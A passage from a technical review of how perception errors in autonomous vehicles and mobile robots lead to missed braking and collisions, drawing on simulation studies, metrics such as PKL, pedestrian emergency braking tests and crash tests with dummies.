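Taiwo and Ekechi measured how much of the error came from perception and how much from the rule. They switched from true to estimated positions and from the ideal planar rule to the lateral rule, in both orders, and averaged the effects of each switch. In Zara01, switching to estimated positions raised missed danger from zero to 56.7 percent under the planar rule and from zero to 38.8 percent under the lateral rule, so perception's share is the average, 47.8 percentage points. Switching to the lateral rule made no difference with true positions and reduced missed danger by 17.9 points with estimated ones, so the rule's share is about −8.9 points.

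In Hotel, perception errors added 74.0 percentage points to the rate of missed stops, and the lateral rule removed 3.5. The lateral rule increased unnecessary stops, raising the share of safe samples with a stop by 6.9 points in Zara01 and 6.3 in Hotel. Perception errors lowered that share by 1.1 and 2.8 points, respectively, but only because a robot cannot stop unnecessarily for someone it has not detected.

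Most of the danger missed under the planar rule involved people for whom the software had no position. These cases accounted for 33.0 of the 56.7 points in Zara01 and 64.2 of the 77.5 in Hotel. The rest came from wrong positions, which a larger margin can offset.

The misses in Zara01 may also have been clustered. The software produced a fresh position for 40 percent of samples, and the tracker could keep estimating a position through two misses in a row. If the misses had been independent, about 23 percent of samples would have had no position, but 33 percent of dangerous samples had none. The same calculation for Hotel gives 62 percent, close to the actual 64, so Hotel shows little sign of clustering. The comparison is rough because the calculated figures cover all samples, while the actual figures cover only dangerous ones.

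These miss rates do not apply directly to a warehouse robot. The fixed cameras filmed the scenes from above, and Taiwo and Ekechi had not trained the detector for such views. A robot's camera would see people from lower down and often from closer, so its recall could be much higher. At 20 frames a second, it would also have eight times as many chances to detect someone. On the other hand, the software used the hand-marked positions to match detections to pedestrians, which removed identity switches, and the scoring excluded false detections.

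The robots were also imaginary and never moved, so the study has no data on braking distance or impact speed. A missed danger means only that a person was close while the output was "proceed".

### Replaying braking decisions

Researchers can run a similar test with recordings from cars, which are at least filmed from a moving vehicle. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fed camera images from three driving datasets to a simple braking controller. It grouped consecutive frames that required braking into episodes, and counted an episode as missed if the controller never braked during it.

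With images 960 pixels wide, the controller missed 31 percent of the episodes in nuScenes, 18 percent in Argoverse 2 and 48 percent in Argoverse-HD. With full-resolution images it missed 35, 17 and 45 percent, so the extra detail made no consistent difference. These rates are probably much higher than a commercial car's, because the detector had no special training on driving data and the positions came from a single camera.

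Better detection can make braking worse. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, doubled the image width from 320 to 640 pixels and compared the resulting commands with those the scene required. In the nuScenes dataset, the larger width changed the braking score in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and planners, 34 to 62 percent of the changes were for the worse.

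In one frame, the detector found a bus in the larger image that it had previously missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but its estimated position was inside it, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. An accuracy score would improve because the detector found one more real object.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Some metrics therefore run a planner on the detector's output and measure how the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on nuScenes to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds. Its output is a probability for each cell of a grid at each moment. They run it once with the true objects, giving probabilities P, and once with the detected ones, giving Q. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference over all moments t and cells x:

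PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) ln(Pₜ(x)/Qₜ(x))

A perfect detector scores zero. If at one moment the planner gives a 90 percent chance of waiting and a 10 percent chance of driving on, and a missed pedestrian reverses these numbers, the score is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76.

PKL gave more weight to missed vehicles that were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to do so. When PKL and standard metrics ranked the severity of errors differently, people agreed with PKL's ranking 79 percent of the time. The score assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds.

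*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that PKL and average precision, a standard accuracy score, agreed overall but not in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, at night or in rain. For one detector, average precision was 0.49 when the car was stationary and 0.51 when it was moving very slowly, but the PKL error rose from 0.13 to 1.35.

A large change of plan is not always dangerous. In the example above, a phantom pedestrian that made the car wait instead of driving on would also score 1.76. PKL alone therefore cannot distinguish a likely collision from an unnecessary stop.

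*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes scoring perception errors by their effect on the planner's objective, and reports that this catches serious errors that PKL misses. In one of its examples, perception errors turned gentle braking into an abrupt stop, with about 100 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) keeps the usual average precision but counts only visible objects that matter to the plan, and also penalises errors that place an object too far away.

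Pham Cong and colleagues use a planner to decide which parts of an image the detector should process at higher resolution. Their software first processes a small version of the image. It then inserts hypothetical vehicles at different places and checks whether each would change the braking command. It examines the places where a vehicle would change the command at higher resolution, along with the detected objects that justify the current command, and repeats the process until the command is stable.

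The method gave the same command as processing the whole image at higher resolution in about 98 percent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels, but most frames required no braking. In nuScenes, even when the higher-resolution detector processed the whole image, it found fewer than half of the objects that required braking and that the first pass on the small image had missed.

### Zones in which an error could cause a collision

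A planner-based score may change whenever the planning software does. To avoid this, *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses the equations of motion to work out where an error could matter under any planner.

They applied this to phantom vehicles, which are false detections that can make a car brake so hard that another hits it from behind. For each phantom, they checked whether any combination of steering by the car and movement by the phantom could make the two collide before the car stopped. They assumed that the car would react after 0.5 seconds and brake at 3.5 m/s². If no combination led to a collision, the car would never need to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², so they counted the false detection as harmless.

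In the nuScenes data, the detector reported 4,644 phantom vehicles, and only 35 of them were in the critical zone. A simple circle based on the car's stopping distance contained 305 of the phantoms, but only 22 of those 35. The circle does not account for a phantom's speed and direction, so it contained many that could not reach the car and missed some that were farther away but approaching.

Topan and colleagues deliberately made their zone large by assuming that both vehicles might steer towards each other and by ignoring walls and kerbs. They apply it to one frame at a time, so it does not show whether an error lasted long enough to affect braking. They leave missed detections and pedestrians to future work. To cover those cases, the zone would have to include everyone who could reach the robot's path before the robot stopped.

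A safety metric also needs a record of who was actually present. *FRESHR-GSI* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) calculates a safety index for mobile robots from the robot's braking distance and each person's distance, relative speed and direction. The software skips any moment when the camera detects nobody, so a robot that drove towards an undetected worker would not get a bad score for it.

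### Estimating the risk of an error while driving

The same idea can help a car decide during a drive whether to stop for a suspected error. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes software that acts when a monitor detects a disagreement, such as an obstacle that appears in the radar data but not in the camera data. The software constructs an alternative scene that includes the obstacle, then predicts how the original and alternative scenes might develop if the car follows its current plan.

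Each prediction gets a risk cost, based for example on the time left before a collision. If A is the cost in the scene as the car perceives it and B the cost in the alternative, the relative risk is:

P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

The risk is the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous when the perceived one is not. The threshold θ is set so that most predicted costs in the perceived scene fall below it. An undetected car raises the risk sharply if it is in the planned path but barely changes it if it is in a distant lane.

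The two costs are related because most of the scene is the same in both. The software therefore estimates how often they are high together and puts a statistical bound on the result before it raises an alarm. Antonante and colleagues tested it on 100 perception failures they created in nuPlan, a planning dataset and simulator. The software's F1 score, which combines the share of real dangers caught with the share of alarms that were justified, was twice that of the best existing method.

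The estimate depends on the monitor, and the alternative scene must include what is actually there. If the camera and the radar both miss a worker, there is no disagreement to investigate, and the car continues its original plan.

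## Injected perception errors in simulation

A simulator, unlike a recorded drive, responds to the software's commands. Researchers can therefore inject a perception error and see how it affects the simulated vehicle's motion.

The simulator stores the true position of every object. At each time step it produces a list of objects for the vehicle, and a program alters the list before it reaches the planner. The program can delete an object, report it late, move it or add one that does not exist. The next list reflects the vehicle's new position, so the test is closed loop. Researchers run the same scene with and without the error and count collisions and unnecessary stops.

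They can also choose when the error happens, for example when the vehicle has only just enough room to stop.

### A lead vehicle that disappears

Ganiuly and colleagues first ran six driving scenarios 120 times each without injected errors, and reported no collisions in highway following. They then briefly deleted the vehicle ahead from the object list. When that vehicle was missing for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3 percent of highway-following runs.

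The emergency braking controller divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed, and brakes when the resulting time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds. While the vehicle is missing from the detections, the controller cannot calculate this time. When the vehicle reappears, the controller treats it as a new object and restarts its assessment of the danger. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

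Suppose the car is closing on another vehicle at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². If it starts braking 1.2 seconds before it would collide, it has 12 metres and needs 8.3 to avoid the collision. If it starts 0.6 seconds later, it has 6 metres and hits the vehicle at a relative speed of 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h.

False detections had the opposite effect, triggering emergency braking for phantom obstacles in 41.8 percent of highway runs. In almost three quarters of these cases, the phantom obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds of travel in 38.7 percent of the affected runs, which raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

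Two changes to the controller helped. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames prevented 63.7 percent of the false emergency stops. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 percent and made journeys 6.8 percent longer.

The mechanism is more convincing than the exact percentages. The paper does not name its simulator, and the two controllers are simple rules with no planner. Some of the figures also conflict. Emergency braking should require a time to collision below 1.2 seconds, but it occurred in 6.1 percent of the error-free runs, where the lowest reported value is 1.6 seconds. The 0.4-second limit depends on the tracker. A tracker that kept a lost vehicle's track for half a second would probably have prevented many of these collisions.

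### Comparing errors at an intersection

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) compared six types of error at an intersection without traffic lights. The simulated car had to find a gap between five crossing cars that had the right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. Of the 18,356 runs, 8,695 had no injected errors, and a little over 1 percent of those 8,695 ended in a collision.

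| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed detection of one car | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Information delayed by 0.58 seconds | 3.0 times |
| All positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| False detection of a car | 2.2 times |
| Wrong distances to the intersection | No significant change |
| Information delayed by 0.29 seconds | No significant change |

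The two delays show how an error can reduce a safety margin without affecting collisions until the margin is gone. In the runs without injected errors, the car cleared the nearest crossing car by an average of 8.6 metres. At 54 km/h, a crossing car travels 4.4 metres in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds.

The direction of the error also mattered. Rotating the reported positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the scene, so the pattern could reverse at another intersection.

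False detections caused collisions in this study, unlike in the highway tests. A phantom car can presumably make the controller give up a safe gap and aim for a worse one. But the study does not report unnecessary stops, and a car that waited forever at the intersection would count as avoiding a collision.

The table understates how dangerous permanent errors are. Each error had a set probability between 1 and 50 percent. For permanent errors, the software decided at random, once at the start of each run, whether the error would occur, so about four in five of these runs contained no error. If the error-free runs had collisions at the normal rate, roughly one in five of the runs that did contain a permanent error ended in a collision.

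For intermittent errors, the software randomly decided every 14.5 milliseconds whether to inject an error. Even at a 50 percent error rate, the average gap in detection lasted only 29 milliseconds, and a gap of 0.4 seconds would almost never occur. Real misses tend to cluster, so these runs poorly represent a detector that repeatedly loses a person.

The minimum-distance results are harder to trust than the collision results. The average minimum distance fell by about 1.6 metres even at an error probability of 1 percent, although almost none of the permanent-error runs at that setting contained an error, so the two groups of runs may have differed in some other way. As expected, the odds of a collision did not increase significantly at 1 or 5 percent, but were 8.5 times as high at 50 percent.

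### Imitating a detector's errors

Instead of choosing errors by hand, researchers can copy the error statistics of a real detector. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define a perception error model as a function that takes the true objects W and returns approximately what the sensors and perception software would report:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

Here E stands for all the errors, including missed objects and false detections. Researchers estimate it by comparing a detector's output with the true objects in a dataset. They can then test the planner without running the detector or doing the heavy computing needed to generate realistic camera images and lidar points. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* proposed this approach in 2020. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) reports that such error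 models for lidar detectors reduced the computing needed in the CARLA driving simulator while preserving the accuracy of the car's simulated behaviour.

A useful perception error model has to reproduce how long missed detections last as well as how often they happen. Some models compute errors only for objects that exist, so they can never produce a false detection.

A simple way to model gaps in detection is a Markov chain that switches at random between "detected" and "missed" at fixed average rates. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a car following another, and added random noise to the measured distance and speed. The gaps lasted 0.25 seconds on average. In the easier setting they began about every 2.25 seconds, so the vehicle ahead went undetected 11 percent of the time. In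 the harder setting they began about every 0.6 seconds, and it went undetected 43 percent of the time.

They compared their own controller with three common types. At the lower rate of misses, all four controlled the following distance, although two did so less accurately when the vehicle ahead varied its speed. At the higher rate, with the same varying speed, the three common controllers failed, with collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds. The gaps in detection were no longer on average than at the lower rate, but the controllers had less time to recover between them.

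The new controller corrects both distance and speed while it detects the vehicle ahead, but only tries to match that vehicle's speed when detection is lost. Yan and colleagues prove that the average squared error in following distance and speed stays bounded under certain conditions, but this does not rule out a collision in an individual run.

Their setup also makes the controller's task easier by signaling when a detection is missing and still providing a noisy speed estimate during the gap. This information could plausibly be available for a vehicle the car is already following, but not for an object the detector has never found.

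### Errors from a working detector

Simulators can also generate camera images and lidar points for the real perception software, which then makes its own errors. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with Apollo 7.0, released in December 2021. Their software repeatedly added, removed or moved pedestrians, animals and vehicles, and kept changes that exposed new behaviour in the neural networks or more missed detections. They ran 1,200 five-second rounds and continued selected ones for up to 45 seconds.

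The simulations produced eight collisions. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian when it planned its path, lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian in only 45 percent of frames. Detection became reliable only about half a second before impact. Even braking at 7 m/s², a car can slow by only about 13 km/h in that time.

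In another collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the car did not hit anyone.

The search deliberately looked for difficult scenes and the researchers continued only some of them, so eight collisions in 1,200 rounds should not be read as a crash rate. The results also come from an old version of Apollo, run without radar because the simulator did not support it. They are still a useful example of the same mechanism as the vanishing lead vehicle, with errors that nobody had injected.

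More recently, Pham Cong and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of their method for selecting image areas. One program steered the car along a route without reacting to other road users, and the braking controller acted on the detector's output. Preventable collisions occurred in 6 of 465 runs with full-resolution images, in 8 at a lower resolution and in 2 with their method. These numbers are too small to rank the versions by safety, but their method caused significantly fewer unnecessary hard-braking events than the alternatives.

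### Passing uncertainty to the planner

A detector usually reports a single class for each object, even when the class is uncertain. It could instead report probabilities, such as 60 percent cyclist and 40 percent pedestrian. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that predict the paths of road users. The models are nearly identical, except that HAICU uses class probabilities and Trajectron++ does not.

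The planner avoids the area predicted to contain each road user with a chosen probability. A prediction that is too spread out blocks the car's path, while one in the wrong place misses where the road user actually goes. In closed-loop nuPlan tests with eight-second predictions, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. With three-second predictions, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64.

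Any benefit from class probabilities in these scores must have come from training, because nuPlan does not provide them during the drive. Shah and colleagues had trained both models on a different dataset that does. A much simpler model, which assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity, scored 0.72 at eight seconds, so much of the difference reflects how poorly the planner did with Trajectron++.

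The study gives better evidence that a smaller position error does not guarantee safer motion when the planner uses probabilities. At eight seconds, HAICU's predicted positions in nuPlan were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, with an average error of 5.7 metres against 4.7, even when counting only the best of five predictions. But HAICU's probabilities fitted the actual paths better, and the car drove better using its predictions.

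### Driving models without an object list

An end-to-end model uses a single network to go from sensor data to a path, so it has no object list from which researchers could delete a worker. They can instead replace the model's learned perception with the true scene and measure how much the driving improves. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) does this in CARLA with PLUTO, which normally receives the true objects and map, and VAD, which uses cameras.

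PLUTO's driving score fell only from 64.7 to 61.4 when it received VAD's camera-based information instead of true scene information. Giving VAD the true information raised its score from 44.3 to 48.8. Changes to VAD's internal design and training raised it more, to 56.4, without any true scene information.

Planning therefore seems to limit these two models more than perception does. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), which connected textbook planners to the perception part of UniAD, another end-to-end model, also suggests this. On recorded drives, one textbook planner had a collision rate of 0.14 percent, compared with 0.53 percent for UniAD's own planner.

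Perception errors can still be harmful. Even when given the true scene, PLUTO completed only 36 percent of its routes without a serious violation, and this many planning failures can hide the effect of perception errors.

Another approach is to degrade the sensor data. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) added heavy noise to the inputs of five end-to-end models and let each model adapt while driving. With adaptation, one of the models had collisions on four of ten routes instead of seven, but with so few routes the difference could easily be chance.

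Timing errors can affect even planners that do not track objects. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested planners that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. Randomly dropping frames had little effect, but the planners were much more sensitive to an outdated latest observation. Replacing only that observation with a fresh one partly restored their normal decisions.

*UniTeD* (2026) points out that planning errors accumulate in closed-loop driving too. A car that has drifted out of its lane has to perceive and plan from an unusual position, where its next error may be larger.

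A model can also combine direct sensor input with a short list of important objects. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an end-to-end planner a separate representation of elements such as traffic lights, so researchers can inject errors in the usual way. The paper reports that performance declined gradually as the researchers removed elements, added false ones or changed their distances.

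### From simulated collisions to real risk

Simulation is good at showing what a perception error causes and how long it must last to do harm, but it cannot show how often the error happens. The 27.3 percent collision rate applies only when the vehicle ahead disappears from the perception output for long enough at a bad moment. If this happened once in 10,000 approaches, it would cause about one collision in 37,000 approaches; if it happened once in 100, it would cause about one in 370. Data from real sensors are needed to tell which figure is closer, and the quality of those data limits the accuracy of any perception error model built from them.

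Simulation tests also inject errors in isolation. In heavy rain, a detector may miss several road users at once and misjudge the distance to others, while the wet road lengthens the braking distance. A test that deletes one car on a dry road doesn't cover these combined effects.

Simulating the sensors themselves only partly solves the problem. Pham, Yang and Yang note that rain, lighting and surface materials strongly affect real lidar, and that the gap between real and simulated lidar still needs study. Piazzoni and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on synthetic data transfer poorly to real data, and vice versa.

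Even runs without injected errors can be unrealistic. The simulator used for *Patronus* (2026), an experimental driving system, gives the planner the exact position of everyone within 60 metres, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The system's developers therefore describe its scores as an upper limit on its performance with real sensors.

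## Physical tests of detection, braking and impact

Physical tests cover what simulators reproduce poorly, such as how cloth and chrome reflect light, how quickly real brakes build up force and what a collision does to a body. These tests are slow and expensive, so most have only a few runs per condition.

### Test pieces in a vehicle's path

Testers use standard shapes in place of people. Marvel and Bostelman's *Towards Mobile Manipulator Safety Standards* explains that in the standards for automated guided vehicles (AGVs), an upright cylinder 7 centimetres across represents a lower leg, and a 20-centimetre cylinder on its side represents a person lying down.

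For *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* (2012), Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) moved test pieces into the path of a moving AGV. Its safety laser scanner swept a plane 10 centimetres above the floor and triggered a stop for anything within two metres ahead. In the emergency-stop runs, the AGV always stopped past the line where the test piece crossed, so it would have hit a person there. The scanner triggered the stop, but this AGV had no mechanical brake and coasted. It stopped sooner when its controller actively slowed it down.

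The US safety standard of the time did not require a vehicle to stop for an object that suddenly appeared within its stopping distance. A vehicle could therefore comply and still hit someone who stepped out at the last moment.

A shiny flat plate caused the opposite problem, making the AGV stop and start repeatedly as it approached, because reflections produced readings much closer than the plate itself. The standards for these scanners require them to shut down when a highly reflective surface blinds them. This makes unnecessary stops more likely but prevents the vehicle from driving blind.

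NIST also tried cameras that measure depth across a whole image. *Experiments Toward Non-contact Safety Standards for Automated Industrial Vehicles* (Bostelman, Hong and Madhavan) describes an early trial with a stationary vehicle, in which one of these cameras faced cloth-covered posts about as thick as a limb. The camera was accurate to within a centimetre at up to 1.6 metres, but at 3.1 metres it placed the posts 25 centimetres too near. It also measured the distance to a reflector 11 metres away as 3.5 metres, because its readings restart from zero every 7.5 metres. Both errors would tend to cause needless braking rather than a collision. The camera also detected a mannequin's leg lying on the floor, but with settings that picked up objects farther away as well.

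The standard pieces represent adult workers. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) made pieces for testing robots in public spaces. These represent a five-year-old child standing and squatting, a hiking pole and the chrome leg of a charcoal grill. They covered all but the grill leg in denim or molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. The depth camera on a litter-collecting robot detected the pieces in most tests, but missed the grill leg in at least one. A floor-sweeping robot with a certified laser scanner stopped in time for a black cylinder and at the top of some stairs.

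The testers scored each test only as pass or fail, so the results do not give a detection rate. The testers also did not repeat the safety tests once the robots were working among the public.

The litter robot's camera had no safety rating, so its safety function relied on a bumper that stops the robot on contact. Bumpers can also fail to detect obstacles. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, used a robot arm to push a plastic AGV bumper against test pieces. The bumper worked in head-on collisions and at angles of up to about 30 degrees. When the test piece pressed on it from the side, close to the vehicle's body, its switch did not trigger within the load limits of the test. When the test piece pressed slightly farther out, the bumper travelled almost 25 centimetres after first contact before the switch triggered.

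### Overhanging objects, carried loads and glass

A scanner plane 10 centimetres above the floor passes through the middle of the cylinder that represents a person lying down. It would pass over a hand or forearm flat on the floor, and under a table top or a raised forklift fork. MH&L News' *AGVs and Forklifts Gaining Sight for Safety* notes that a vehicle can miss overhanging objects even with several flat scanners at different heights, and recommends safety-rated 3D sensors.

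Marvel and Bostelman found that neither the AGV standards nor the robot arm standards of 2013 covered a person carrying a large load into a vehicle's path. If a worker holds a ladder that sticks out a metre in front, a low scanner measures the distance to the worker's legs, so the robot has a metre less to stop in than it calculates.

Cameras and lasers have difficulty detecting glass because most of the light passes through it. The evidence here comes from field incidents rather than controlled tests. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) describes two delivery robots that hit glass bus shelters in Chicago within two days in March 2026. According to the first robot's operator, all three of its sensors failed at once. Such shared failures undermine calculations that assume sensors fail independently. In the second case, dull light made the glass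 hard to detect, and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter.

Clean glass is harder to detect than dirty glass, so a robot that passes a test at a dusty shelter might fail after rain. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass, because sound does not pass through it as light does.

### Emergency braking for pedestrians

The largest set of recent braking tests covers driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars, which brake if a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The success rates below do not apply to driverless cars, because they have no driver to fall back on and usually have more sensors.

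For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized target crossing the road at 5 km/h. At night the cars used low beams on an unlit track. The target wore either ordinary clothing or the reflective shirt and trousers of a road worker. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

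| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, reflective clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, reflective clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of these four cars hit the target in all 16 night runs, so the technology has improved considerably.

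The Accord's results show the effect of late detection. By day, it began braking about 11.5 metres from the target and stopped with more than two metres to spare. At night, it did not respond in two of the five runs. In two others, it began braking at 8.9 and 9.9 metres and stopped just over a metre short of the target. In the fifth, it began braking at 5.9 metres and hit the target at 17.5 km/h. If it had braked constantly at 1 g, the peak rate AAA recorded in that run, it would have hit the target at about 11 km/h, so the time the brakes took to build up force probably added several kilometres per hour to the impact speed.

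Braking early does not guarantee that a car will stop in time. In one night run, the Malibu began braking 8.8 metres from the target and hit it at 35 km/h. In another, it began braking at 8.9 metres and stopped 1.2 metres short. Its peak deceleration was a third lower in the run where it hit the target. Intermittent detection could explain this, but AAA does not give a cause.

Some of the successes also depended on the test driver, who released the accelerator after each warning. By day, with the target in ordinary clothing, the Tesla issued warnings but never braked automatically. When the driver lifted off, the car slowed at no more than 0.2 g, and at that rate it would need over 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The warnings came 24 to 27 metres from the target, so in the three runs without a collision the car must still have been moving as the target walked clear. In the other two runs,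 it hit the target at about 26 km/h.

Five runs are too few to prove that reflective clothing made the Accord perform worse, but another study found a similar effect. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which three 2023 SUVs approached a crossing mannequin at night, also at 40 km/h. The cars hit it in 59 percent of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 percent of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent and the Subaru Forester in 2 percent.

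The Honda never slowed for a mannequin in a reflective jacket or with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The Mazda never slowed for the strips either, but it cut its speed by more than half on average for the jacket. Kidd and Spivey suggest that on black clothing the strips may look like separate pieces rather than a human shape. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person, but they may hide a worker from a vehicle that relies on automatic detection.

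Street lighting helped only in some combinations. When the mannequin wore black, the Mazda cut its speed by about 30 percent both without street lighting and at 10 lux, but by 84 percent at 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends for crossings.

### Crash tests with adult and child dummies

If a robot stops too late, the harm depends on how its remaining speed affects the person it hits. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a small mobility robot into a 15 kg child dummy, about the size of a three- to five-year-old, and an 81.5 kg adult male dummy. The robot weighed 60 kg alone, similar to a delivery robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

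The tests covered three speeds. The highest, 3.1 m/s, represents a robot at 1.5 m/s meeting a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The table shows the estimated risks for the 133 kg robot. "Serious" means level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which the car industry uses to grade injuries.

| Injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious head injury, child | Very low | Very low | 14% |
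| Serious chest injury, child | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Fractured shinbone, adult | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

The head estimate uses the head injury criterion, which combines the strength and duration of the head's acceleration within a 15-millisecond window. The child's score was 10 at 1.0 m/s, 44 at 1.5 m/s and 549 at 3.1 m/s. These scores rise with roughly the 3.5th power of speed, so halving the impact speed divides the score by about 11. The car industry treats a score of 500, or a 5 percent risk of serious injury, as acceptable.

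A slow collision can still cause a serious head injury if it knocks someone over. In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy's head hit the ground hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The adult dummy's head did so in one of the three trials in which that dummy fell. Paez-Granados and Billard also give overall figures of 70 percent at low speed and 66 percent at high speed, which are hard to reconcile with those counts, but both sets of figures support the finding about slow collisions. A dummy cannot step back or catch itself, so the tests do not show how often real people would fall.

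### Free impact and crushing

In these tests, the robot pushed the dummy away. In a free impact like this, the energy that deforms the head and the robot's surface depends on the reduced mass of the two:

reduced mass = 1/(1/robot mass + 1/head mass)

The child dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg. The reduced mass cannot exceed that, however heavy the robot is, because a light head quickly reaches the robot's speed and the robot then does no further work on it. In simulations, Paez-Granados and Billard likewise found that the risk to a child's head changed little once the robot weighed more than 20 kg.

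If the person is pinned against a wall or a rack, their body and the robot's covering and brakes must absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, which is proportional to its mass. The table compares free and pinned impacts at 1.5 m/s. It treats the head as separate from the body in a free impact, and ignores any push from the motors.

| Robot mass (kg) | Free impact with a child's head (joules) | Crushing against a wall (joules) |
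|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 23 |
| 60 | 2.9 | 68 |
| 133 | 3.0 | 150 |
| 600 | 3.0 | 675 |

The robot's mass matters somewhat more for a blow to the chest than for one to the head, because more of the child's body resists the robot. At 3.1 m/s, the estimated risk of serious chest injury was 32 percent with the 60 kg robot and 51 percent with the 133 kg one.

Force limits also differ between brief impacts and sustained clamping. Norcross and colleagues list limits from early drafts of a safety specification for robot arms that work beside people. For an adult's chest, the limit is 210 newtons in a brief impact and 140 newtons in clamping. They argue that contact between an AGV and a person is best treated as clamping, since the vehicle may keep pressing for longer than the person takes to react.

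The draft also gives a chest stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the chest behaved like a simple spring and the robot had no padding and did not brake, a 60 kg robot would reach the clamping limit at about 0.11 m/s and a 600 kg robot at 0.04 m/s. The limits are meant to prevent anything worse than surface injuries, so exceeding them does not mean a serious injury is likely. But these low speeds show why a heavy vehicle in a narrow aisle needs to stop before contact, and why a bumper that fails to trigger is dangerous there.

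Changing a robot's operating mode can remove its safety margin. Memmesheimer and colleagues drove a litter robot into force-measuring devices at 0.3 m/s, its target speed when driving itself, and the impact force was acceptable. Under remote control, the robot went faster and exceeded the acceptable force.

### The impact speed a late stop may leave

Paez-Granados and Billard advise keeping the impact speed below 1.5 m/s. In their tests and simulations, the risk of serious injury from the blow itself stayed below 5 percent under this limit. This limit does not cover broken legs or falls. An adult's risk of a fractured shinbone was above 5 percent even at 1.0 m/s.

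By the impact-speed formula, a robot with the example robot's brakes could detect a standing person up to 0.75 metres too late and still hit them at no more than the 1.5 m/s limit.

The limit applies to the closing speed, so a person walking towards the robot removes that margin. The warehouse robot that detected someone only one metre ahead stayed within the limit if the person stood still, but if they walked towards it, the collision was as fast as the fastest crash tests. Someone who walks into a stationary robot at 1.6 m/s already exceeds the limit, so braking alone cannot always keep a collision within it. A soft surface helps in that case. In the simulations, replacing hard plastic with rubber reduced the head injury score by up to 93 percent.

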